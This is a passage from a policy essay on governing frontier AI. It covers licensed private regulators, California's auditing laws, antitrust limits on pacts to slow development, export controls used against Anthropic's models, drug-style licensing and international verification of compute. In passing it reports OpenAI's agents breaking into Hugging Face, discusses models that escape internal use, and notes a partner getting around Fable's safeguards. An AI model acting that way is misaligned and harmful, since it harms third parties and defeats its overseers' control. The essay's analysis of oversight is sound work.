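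Altman reportedly told OpenAI staff that an industry standards body would have to form without the US government leading the effort. Such a body would be quicker to set up, but it would depend on companies' goodwill unless membership were compulsory, as it is with FINRA, or a regulator stood behind it, as one does with INPO.

### Private regulators with a government licence

Ball proposes offering companies something they want in exchange for compliance. A legislature would set up a commission to license several private regulators with technical skill and independence from the industry. Each would publish its own safety standards. A developer could choose a regulator, submit to an annual audit and receive a certificate if it met that regulator's standards.

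In return, nobody could sue the developer for harm caused by others misusing its models. The protection would not cover a developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and the private regulator could withdraw it from one that broke the rules. Ball argues that AI is becoming a general platform like the telephone network, and victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the telephone company. He expects that, without this arrangement, judges and juries with no special knowledge of AI would write the first real standards through individual lawsuits.

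The drawback is that some victims could no longer recover money from the company best able to pay. Ball suggests milder versions, such as a protection that stops above a certain level of damage, or a presumption in court that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the victim proves otherwise.

A company that can choose its regulator may choose a lenient one. Ball's main safeguard is collective punishment. If a private regulator ignored violations, the commission could revoke its licence, and every developer it had certified would lose protection, including those that did nothing wrong. This would give developers a reason to avoid lax regulators. He also suggests making private regulators' staff sell their shares in AI companies, keeping recent industry employees off the regulators' boards and capping the proportion of staff who come from the industry.

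Ball admits that revocation is "a blunt instrument". A commission might also hesitate to use it, because frontier developers are so few that revoking one licence could remove protection from half the industry at once. Letting companies choose who assesses them carries a risk already seen in finance. Before the 2008 crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave many bad securities top ratings even though they competed with each other.

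The protection covers misuse by customers. It would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, because Ball leaves developers fully liable when a model they are using internally escapes and harms somebody. But he wants private regulators to examine the whole company, including models it never releases, so their standards could still cover such a case. The regulators could in principle also limit pace, but one that told its clients to slow down would probably lose them to a regulator that did not.

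### What California enacted

California considered a bill, SB 813, that was close to Ball's plan. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* lists the bill's source as Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow. Under an early version, the state's attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models, and courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that legislators later removed both provisions.

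Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, together with AB 1405, which regulates AI auditors. They differ from the proposal in several ways:

| | Ball's proposal | SB 813 and AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves the private bodies | A commission of officials and outside experts | California's Government Operations Agency |
| Must developers take part? | No | No |
| What developers gain | Protection from lawsuits over misuse by others | Evidence that may help them in court |
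| How auditors stay independent | Selling shares; limits on staff from the industry | No payment that depends on the result; a 12-month wait before auditing work they were responsible for |
| What happens if a body is lax | It loses its licence and all its clients lose protection | It can lose its official status |

The most important change is in what developers gain from an audit. Under the final text, published in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. Lawyers are unsure what that means in practice. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. That would give developers a much weaker reason to volunteer than immunity would.

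AB 1405 is stricter, but it regulates auditors rather than developers. From January 2029, anyone who audits an AI system for compliance with Californian law must register with the state, keep records for ten years and avoid conflicts of interest. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reported that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill, said the industry could not be expected to "grade its own homework". Yet neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor, so companies can still assess their own systems.

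SB 813 uses the industry's knowledge by requiring the agency to consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, but the state writes the criteria for approving auditors. OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared California would create separate rules while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

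California may go further. On 18 September Newsom ordered officials to report by 16 November on stronger measures, including stationing approved auditors inside frontier companies, having them verify the companies' safety frameworks, and introducing a "kill switch" that the government would verify.

### Capture by the largest companies

Capture happens when a regulator serves the companies it is meant to control. An industry body is clearly at risk of this, because those companies would design it. They could choose standards that they already meet, or require audits that cost them little but would ruin a small competitor. Lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology firms have asked whether joint work on safety standards would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing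 of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption from antitrust law "a ruse", though they propose a way to structure safety talks until the federal government takes the lead.

Ball replies that government regulators can be captured too, and by more groups. Doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies could lobby a single AI regulator to protect their jobs from automation. He also wrote in 2025 that technology companies had seldom lobbied for rules that would keep competitors out. That record is less reassuring now that the largest developers are asking for common rules, though they may well be sincere.

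The risk depends heavily on which companies a rule affects most. A limit on the largest training runs would restrict the incumbents, while requiring an expensive audit of every developer would burden newcomers most. Reserving most board seats for outsiders, as FINRA does, also reduces the risk if the outsiders know enough to challenge the industry's experts.

### May competitors agree to slow down?

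Antitrust law is a more immediate obstacle. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever the reason. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, regards an agreement among AI laboratories to pause development as a hard case.

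Common tests and shared warnings about security flaws are easier to defend in court, because companies can still compete to build the best model. An agreement to slow down is riskier because a court could see it as competitors agreeing to restrict output or innovation, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*.

A safety motive would not by itself make an agreement between AI developers lawful under US antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a professional society that had forbidden engineers to bid against one another on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected this defence because the argument assumed that competition itself was harmful, and Congress had already decided in favour of competition. An agreement to slow AI because the race is dangerous relies on a similar argument. The developers would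 have a stronger legal position if they agreed on a safety standard that every model had to meet, and then competed to meet it first.

In September 2026 four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging an illegal agreement to slow development. They say that slower progress makes their paid subscriptions less valuable. They accept that AI should slow down for safety, but object to companies arranging it privately. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies made an agreement, because a company may lawfully decide to slow down on its own, even if its competitors then do the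 same.

Companies can ask the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department for advice in advance, but Just Security reports that an answer often takes months. The agencies have also withdrawn their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. A law that gives some protection to joint research requires companies to notify the government, which seldom suits informal cooperation in a fast-moving field. This uncertainty may already have had an effect. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models that were already public, and ICLE suggests that antitrust concerns may limit work on unreleased ones.

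Amodei wants a narrow waiver, but Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, says companies can cooperate on safety without one. Both could be right, because Lehane was talking about safety, while Amodei's difficulty is with pace. An American waiver would also have limits. Constantin (2026) points out in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Europe has no equivalent body that the companies could ask.

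Finance offers a model for a more durable solution. In 1975 the Supreme Court ruled that the New York Stock Exchange's fixed commissions, which would ordinarily have been illegal price fixing, were immune from antitrust law because the Securities and Exchange Commission had the power to supervise them. An AI industry body might be able to set limits on pace in the same way, but Congress would first have to pass a law putting a government agency in charge of supervising it, and the body would lose much of its advantage in speed.

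## The case for national governments

The industry bodies with the most power over their members, such as FINRA and INPO, have government backing. Some people want governments to decide about frontier AI directly. They argue that the worst harms would fall on people outside the company developing it, that only a state can compel, inspect and punish, and that sellers of other dangerous products already need permission.

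Anthropic made the first of these points itself when it explained why it needed a Trust. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, extends the point with an argument about limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested. The state grants this protection on the assumption that somebody will insure, regulate or compensate for the harm a company may do. If a chemical plant explodes, insurers and compensation funds can pay the victims. Nobody could pay for a catastrophe that threatened humanity, so the only remedy is to act beforehand, through licences, independent tests and legal authority to halt the work. The argument is strong for the gravest risks but weak for harms such as fraud committed with a chatbot, where a court can still award damages.

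A government can also demand documents under threat of prosecution, and its rules bind companies that would never join an industry body. In *Slippery slop*, Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, points out that existing laws on negligence, defective products and deceptive business practices apply to AI developers. She says enforcers should already be holding executives responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. These laws mostly apply after somebody has been hurt, and she therefore wants Congress to consider mandatory tests, independent supervision and breaking up the largest companies. But she also writes that even popular bills with support from both parties now fail in Congress, which is a reason to doubt that it will do what she asks.

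Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, also supports government regulation. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Wheeler (2026) considers how to make laboratories take decisions in the public interest. At an event in December 2025, he called for replacing industrial-era rules with frameworks that define companies' obligations and manage risks to the whole system, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025). Such frameworks would probably leave companies more freedom over their methods than Khan's comparison with drugs and nuclear material suggests.

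### Tallarita's warning

The best-known legal version of the argument is *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (Tallarita, 2023), published in December 2023, just after OpenAI's nonprofit board had dismissed Sam Altman and taken him back within days. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard professor, concluded from the episode that a company serious about a social purpose had to limit the power of both its investors and its executives. He doubted that such limits would last, because of what the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call "amoral drift", the tendency of profit to override other aims. He thought independent directors would not solve the problem, because directors need encouragement as well as independence to pursue the social goal. He saw more hope in making safety profitable, if private governance could work at all.

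He warned that if an AI system became uncontrollable, it would already be too late for a board to switch it off. Board Agenda quotes his conclusion that corporate governance can help "in the transitional phase" but cannot replace public governance of catastrophic risks in the long run.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both strengthened their structures since then, but OpenAI's firmest protections came out of negotiations with two state attorneys general, which tends to support Tallarita's argument. His point about timing is weaker, because a regulator that learned of an uncontrollable system afterwards would also be too late. A government can, however, force all companies to accept checks earlier than they would choose to.

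Strine (2025), a former chief justice of Delaware, also stresses the lasting importance of outside regulation. He warns against letting corporations undermine it.

### What governments can do today

None of the authorities below has to approve a frontier model before its developer trains or releases it.

| Authority | Training run | Release | What it learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | No clear power to stop one | Can restrict or withdraw a model in Europe | Notice of the largest models; documents; serious incidents; its own test results |
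| US federal government | No general power | No general power, though it used export controls in June 2026 | Mostly what companies volunteer |
| California | Cannot stop one | Cannot stop one | Safety frameworks; incidents; summaries of risk from internal use |
| New York, from January 2027 | Cannot stop one | Cannot stop one | Safety frameworks; incidents |
| United Kingdom | Cannot stop one | Cannot stop one | Results of tests that companies agree to |

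The European Union has the strongest written powers. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 calculations, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, protect it from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, run its own tests, require safeguards, and restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

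The Commission's AI Office does this work. It had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many of them work on other things, such as promoting European AI. A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts can send the office a formal alert about a model they suspect poses a concrete risk across the Union. The panel partly makes up for the office's shortage of specialists.

European law applies mainly once a model reaches the market. The Act largely exempts earlier research and development, so it is unclear how far it covers a model that a company keeps for internal use, like the one behind the attack on Hugging Face. A developer could also respond to a restriction by withdrawing from Europe and continuing elsewhere. The enforcement powers are only four months old, and the Commission would normally ask for information and talk to the developer before restricting a model. Europe's experience is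 therefore more useful so far for drafting such a law than for judging how well one works.

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, has considerable expertise but no power to compel developers. It tests their frontier models before release, by agreement. It is not a regulator and doesn't certify models as safe. A developer that dislikes its findings can release the model anyway or refuse the institute access next time. The institute can make a careless release embarrassing, but only if it is free to publish its findings.

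American states have focused on making companies disclose more. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger to life. They must also send the office regular summaries of any catastrophic risk they find in their internal use of models, which European law may not cover. New York's legislature passed a bill that would have forbidden developers to release a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law. The New York law takes effect in January 2027 and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident.

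### Washington's task force and testing body

The US federal government has a task force and a testing body but no licensing law. President Trump announced the task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October 2026, a few days after the Accord. He had just ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which explains the name. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. All four have law degrees, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. Clayton also has an engineering degree, and Kupor was a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

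The Force has 120 days to report to Trump, so its report is due in early 2027. It will cover cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of too much regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Its reported charter also includes the question of whether laboratories should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get round their safeguards. The White House has published few details, and nothing made public so far gives the Force authority to stop a model. However, some of its members run agencies with their own powers, such as the Federal Trade Commission, which can investigate companies and take them to court.

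The testing body, where Paul Christiano is an adviser, is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It evaluates models that developers agree to submit. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the administration had finished a voluntary framework for such tests in August but had not published it, making it hard for outsiders to know what the government was asking of developers.

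### How Washington stopped a model in June

The federal government has nevertheless taken a frontier model off the market through export law. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about two new models: Mythos 5, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards for public use. The letter required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model in any country. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

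The government said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that effectively put a cyber weapon within reach. It also said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method was narrow and revealed only minor software flaws, which other companies' public models could also find.

The legal basis was shaky. The department used an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, but a person who sends Fable a question never receives the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the department had itself classified cloud computing as a service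 outside these controls, and had said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, presumably because its members thought existing law did not adequately cover it. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order on similar grounds.

The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after working with Anthropic on Fable for two weeks. That month, OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and gave the model only to a small group of vetted partners. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Altman did not object to extensive safety tests but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

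The episode shows that a government can act as fast as any board and can get a company to comply by asking, but it shows much less about what the law allows. A developer that could check its users' nationality might have kept both models running for Americans, who could have misused them just as easily. The letter also did not forbid Anthropic from training a successor. Rozenshtein points out that controls covering only the weights would not have affected customers but would have shut out foreign researchers whom Anthropic might have needed to fix the problem.

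### Permission before release

Rozenshtein concludes that if Washington means to switch frontier models on and off, Congress should pass a proper law, with standards and a defined procedure. Drug licensing is the usual example. In the United States it works roughly as follows:

1. The company gives the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) laboratory and animal evidence that the drug is safe enough to try on people. The agency has 30 days to object.
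2. The company runs trials, usually in three phases, starting with a few dozen volunteers and ending with hundreds or thousands of patients.
3. It submits the results, which must provide substantial evidence that the drug works and show that its benefits outweigh its risks.
4. The FDA's own scientists examine the data, sometimes with advice from an outside committee, and approve or refuse the drug. A standard review takes about ten months.
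5. The company keeps reporting side effects after the drug goes on sale, and the agency can withdraw its approval.

The company has to show officials, who can refuse approval, that its product is safe. This reverses the usual position in American law, where the government must show that a product is dangerous before it can remove it from the market.

Proposals for AI differ mainly over the power to block a model's release. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* would have the federal testing body decide whether each model is safe to release. According to The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*, Amodei wants a federal agency that can block a release, like the one that regulates aviation. Demis Hassabis, the former chief executive of Google DeepMind, prefers a body like FINRA. A framework published in June, apparently OpenAI's "blueprint" for democratic governance, would require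 a government evaluation before release but would not give the evaluator a veto. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised it for lacking a veto and for setting a deadline after which a developer could release its model even if the evaluators had not finished.

American drug law once had a similar gap. Under a 1938 act, a new drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA objected. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, received an application for the sedative thalidomide. She found the evidence of safety inadequate and kept asking for more, which restarted the 60 days each time, until doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress required the FDA's approval before a new drug could be sold. The old rule had worked in this case because one well-qualified official was stubborn. An AI law that treated a missed deadline as approval would depend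 on similar luck, especially if its evaluators were overworked.

A drug company needs clearance at step 1, years before it sells anything. Drug licensing therefore also addresses a common objection to the comparison, that a frontier model can do harm long before anyone sells it. The equivalent for AI would be clearance before a company begins a large training run or deploys a new model on its internal systems, two of the three points at which Amodei wants a risk assessment.

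The comparison with drugs fails in other ways. A clinical trial can estimate how often a drug injures people because the drug stays the same and researchers can count the injuries, but a model's abilities change when somebody gives it new tools or better instructions. No test can yet show that a model lacks a dangerous ability the way a trial can show that a drug rarely damages the liver. A reviewer would therefore have to judge the developer's safeguards and reasoning, much as a nuclear inspector does.

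Another difference is that patients usually consent to a drug's risks in the hope of getting better, while most people whom a dangerous model might hurt would never have used it. That is a reason to control models more strictly than drugs. But drug-style approval could be too slow for AI. A ten-month review could easily outlast a model's time at the frontier, and a long queue for approval would limit the pace of development without anyone having openly decided to limit it.

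### Too few people, too little time

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could not regulate AI today the way the FDA regulates drugs. Its annual budget is $10 million, roughly one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Its director lost the post in April, days after taking it, and the next one resigned after a few months. The acting head also runs the centre's parent institute.

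An understaffed regulator might do too little good, and it might also do harm. An adviser to INPO argues in the Los Angeles Times (*There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power*, 2026) that a review by officials without the right expertise "can be worse than nothing". A poor review could reassure the public about a dangerous model. City Journal's *A Roadmap for Sensible AI Regulation* goes further, arguing that nobody in government can or should design the rules and that the industry should do so instead.

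The second objection is overstated. The same article approvingly quotes a law professor who says that companies regulate themselves partly to stave off government intervention, so its preferred solution depends on a government that could plausibly intervene. More funding would also help a lot. The Institute for Security and Technology counts about five frontier laboratories and thinks that, with so few, government assessment could be faster than building a market of private assessors from scratch. The FDA pays for much of its drug review with fees from applicants, and AI developers could easily afford similar fees. Hiring is harder because these developers compete for the same specialists, but private evaluators are not far ahead of government. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* observes that no institution, public or private, has yet evaluated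 frontier models at scale.

Governments have also tended to regulate only after damage has been done. The Los Angeles Times column *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) gives several American examples. Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission in 1934, five years after the stock market crash. Doctors had identified black lung, a disease of coal miners, by the mid-nineteenth century, but federal oversight of coal dust began only in 1969. The columnist uses this history to support regulating AI, and it shows that late rules are better than none. But it offers little reassurance about a harm that can happen only once, because rules made afterward would come too late.

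The June order was quick because the department already had a power it could stretch. Most of the delay comes from waiting for a legislature to create such a power. A law could therefore give an agency broad authority now and let it revise the technical standards as models change. This would give officials more discretion, which people who distrust them will not want.

### Political interference

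The US government's treatment of Anthropic gives grounds for distrust. In March 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, labelled the company a supply chain risk, a designation the government usually reserves for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. A federal judge later paused the designation, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). When the export order came in June, Hegseth publicly celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right about the company. The government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other developers' models with comparable hacking skills. The order may still have been justified, but outsiders could not tell because the government issued it in a secret letter and published no standards.

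Officials can also be too gentle with companies they like. CAISSI has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that in October the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press that CAISSI might soften its findings to suit the industry, while others hoped that being closer to the president would bring it more money and attention.

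Since 2023, companies in China have had to pass a security assessment before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. Officials have paid close attention to how models answer political questions. Requiring a licence before release is evidently practicable, but it also lets a government use its approval to pursue other aims.

Amodei accepts the risk and wants a law that lets the government block a release based on evidence from outside assessors, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Such a law could require published criteria, written reasons, equal treatment of comparable models and a quick appeal to a court. These requirements would not stop a determined president, but they would give a company specific grounds to sue, whereas in June the lawyers had to argue about the meaning of "export". An unfair refusal costs a company money and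 can be reversed in weeks, as the June order was, but a company that wrongly approves its own model may do irreversible damage.

### Conflicting laws and a new Congress

A developer now faces frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois as well as in Europe. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all prefer that the United States set one national standard. So far the differences between states look manageable. A company that reports every incident within 24 hours, for example, meets both California's deadlines and New York's. The differences would become serious if one authority ordered a company to publish information that another ordered it to keep secret, or if several authorities began deciding whether to approve models and disagreed.

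The federal government could remove the conflict by overriding the states. In January 2026 the Justice Department set up a group to challenge state AI laws in court. A new task force, announced on 5 November, has absorbed that group's work and will also advise on legislation, according to the National Law Review. At the task force's request, prosecutors must notify it when they seek to open a case involving AI and again before they bring charges, which will probably slow investigations, according to the article. If a court struck down the state laws, or Congress overrode them, before a federal law existed, the country would lose most of its binding rules written for frontier models.

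The Congress elected in November 2026 takes office on 3 January 2027, and any bill not passed by then lapses and must be reintroduced. That applies to the House's bill on remote access and to a measure by Jay Obernolte, a Californian Republican, that would give the federal testing body a permanent basis in law. A House committee approved his measure in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). It would authorise funding for the body but would not let it veto releases. The Force's report will reach Trump in the new Congress's first months and may shape the debate. Some Democrats have already dismissed the Force as a substitute for law, and Representative Lori Trahan complained that it lacked a lasting strategy with authority from Congress. Trump has said that regulation should not stifle AI, and Congress would need a two-thirds majority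 in both houses to override his veto.

Even a well-drafted American law, enforced by a well-funded and independent regulator, could not control AI development abroad. The physicist Steven Koonin argues that a government can regulate the use of AI at home, but he thinks no single country can hold back the development of more capable systems, because researchers publish their methods and anybody can rent the computing power. He probably overstates how many groups could build a frontier model, since only a few companies can now afford one, and most of them are American. The US government could slow those companies considerably, but it could not order a Chinese laboratory to slow down.

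## The case for international institutions

Supporters of international institutions argue that no government acting alone can protect its people from the worst dangers of AI, because those dangers cross borders. A disease designed with a model's help would spread wherever people travel, and an AI agent that escapes its test environment can attack computers in any country. In September 2026 Amodei told the UN Security Council that managing these risks was "ultimately bigger than any one company", according to Legit.ng's *AI CEOs warn UN council of dangers posed by unchecked artificial intelligence* (2026).

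The other half of the argument is about trust. As *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains, a state may refuse to limit its own AI if it can't tell whether others are doing the same, because limiting it alone could put the state at a strategic disadvantage. The history of arms control shows that rivals can cooperate when they share an extreme risk, but they usually want to be able to check on each other.

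Many later proposals build on two papers from 2023. *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, by Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues, suggested a commission to establish scientific consensus, an organisation to set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a partnership to spread access to advanced AI, and a joint project for safety research. *International Governance of Civilian AI*, by Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, described how an international body could certify countries. Governments have since created bodies that assess the facts and develop common tests, but no international body inspects AI developers and no treaty limits how capable a model may be.

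### Agreeing on the facts

The International AI Safety Report is the best-known attempt to give governments a shared account of the evidence. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, leads about 100 experts who summarise what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how developers might reduce them. Governments commissioned the report after a summit at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, and full editions appeared in January 2025 and February 2026. The field moved so quickly that the experts issued two shorter updates in between. They do not recommend policies, which makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to accept the findings.

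The UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. It has 40 members, and Bengio is one of its co-chairs. According to Legit.ng, the panel called for stronger protections after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The United States opposed the panel from early on and voted against appointing its members, but 117 countries supported the appointments.

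Neither body can demand a company's test results, so both depend heavily on what developers publish. Agreement on the facts may also change little by itself. The UN's climate panel published its first assessment in 1990 and governments signed a climate treaty two years later, but global emissions kept rising for decades.

### Setting standards

Common tests would let one government rely on another's results. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, launched a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members have tested the same models together to learn how a test's method and language affect the result.

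This sort of work suits even governments that dislike international regulation, because each country remains free to decide what to do with the results. But China was not a founding member. A standard that American and European institutes agreed on without China would do little to reassure the American and Chinese governments about each other's models.

### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organisation that would certify countries instead of companies. It would agree on minimum standards, which each government would write into its own law and enforce on its own developers. The organisation would audit how well each government did this. Certified countries would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified ones, and could refuse to sell them advanced chips.

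Aviation works similarly. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well governments oversee their airlines, but it cannot ground an aircraft. Much of the pressure to comply comes from access to markets. If American officials conclude that a country's oversight falls short of the agency's standards, that country's airlines cannot add new routes to the United States.

The approach keeps foreign inspectors, who might steal secrets, out of laboratories. But each government would supervise companies it also wants to succeed, and customs officers would struggle to tell whether an uncertified model helped to write a piece of software. A threat to exclude the United States or China from trade would also be hard to carry out, so at least one of them would probably have to join early. The United States might not currently qualify, because it has no federal licensing law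 for frontier models.

OpenAI's leaders suggested a more intrusive model in May 2023, when they wrote that superintelligence would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Governments declare their nuclear material to the IAEA, whose inspectors measure it, check the amounts against the declaration, and install seals and cameras.

### Limiting development by treaty

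A treaty could go further and forbid some models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, published a detailed draft in 2025 called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs that use more than 10^24 calculations, a tenth of the level at which European law presumes systemic risk. Owners of more than 16 leading AI chips, or their equivalent, would have to keep them in monitored facilities. The coalition would also restrict research into building advanced AI with less computing power.

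This limit on training would stop the largest companies from training models on the scale they already use, so a government would have to believe that superintelligence was near and extremely dangerous before it signed. Amodei asked the Security Council for much milder measures: agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, common testing standards, better verification, and international reporting of serious incidents. Of all these measures, only the limit on training would directly determine the pace of development.

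### What inspectors would check

Inspectors can't see from outside a building what a model inside it is able to do. Most verification plans therefore start with computing power, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. An inspection system might work like this:

1. Chip factories would register every advanced chip and report who bought it. Few factories can make these chips, so inspectors would have a manageable number of places to watch.
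2. Governments would declare their large data centres. Satellite images and electricity use could help to reveal any that they left out.
3. Inspectors would visit the declared sites and compare a random sample of chips with the register. Missing chips might be in a secret data centre.
4. They would work out the largest training run that each site could have carried out since the last visit.
5. The developer would explain what its chips had actually been doing, and inspectors would test that explanation.
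6. Inspectors would interview staff, and employees could report violations confidentially.

Step 4 is to multiply the number of chips by the calculations each can do per second, the fraction of that capacity in use, and the number of seconds. A site with 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 calculations per second and running at 40 per cent of capacity, would do about 10^25 calculations in 30 days, which is the European threshold. An inspector who knew only the number of chips and the dates could tell that a smaller site had not crossed it.

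Step 5 is much harder. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed that chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would later give inspectors a record of the run, including its data, settings and saved versions. Inspectors would repeat a few short stretches of training to check that each saved version led to the next and that the fingerprints matched. A developer that had secretly trained a different model would have to invent a consistent training history.

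Parts of the verification process don't work yet. The same calculation can give slightly different answers on different chips, so an honest developer's record may not exactly match the result when the calculation is rerun to check it. A government might also tamper with chips that it owned or had made. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends overlapping safeguards against these problems: security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and methods that rely on people, such as protection for whistleblowers. A state that defeated one safeguard would still have to get past the others. But whistleblowers are hard to protect from their own government, especially in an authoritarian country.

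In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) concede that many of the ideal technical tools for verification are not yet feasible, but argue that physical access, such as inspections of data centres, can often take their place. Verification therefore depends less on a breakthrough in chip design and more on whether governments will let foreign inspectors in.

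Recent events in China show how difficult even counting chips would be. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from rented data centres overseas and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. The institute made that forecast before the United States tightened its rules in November 2026. Inspectors who visited only declared sites in China would have missed both the rented data centres and the smuggled chips. China is also using more chips of its own. Alibaba is training its next flagship model on chips it designed itself, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. A register would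 therefore have to cover Chinese chip factories, and the countries that rent out data centres would have to join the agreement.

Counting chips might not reveal other violations. During reinforcement learning a model produces large numbers of answers, much as it does when it serves customers, so an inspector could mistake one for the other. As methods improve, developers can also reach the same capability with fewer calculations, which weakens any fixed threshold. Somebody could also copy a finished model onto a few storage drives and carry it out of the building.

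### Where the talks stand

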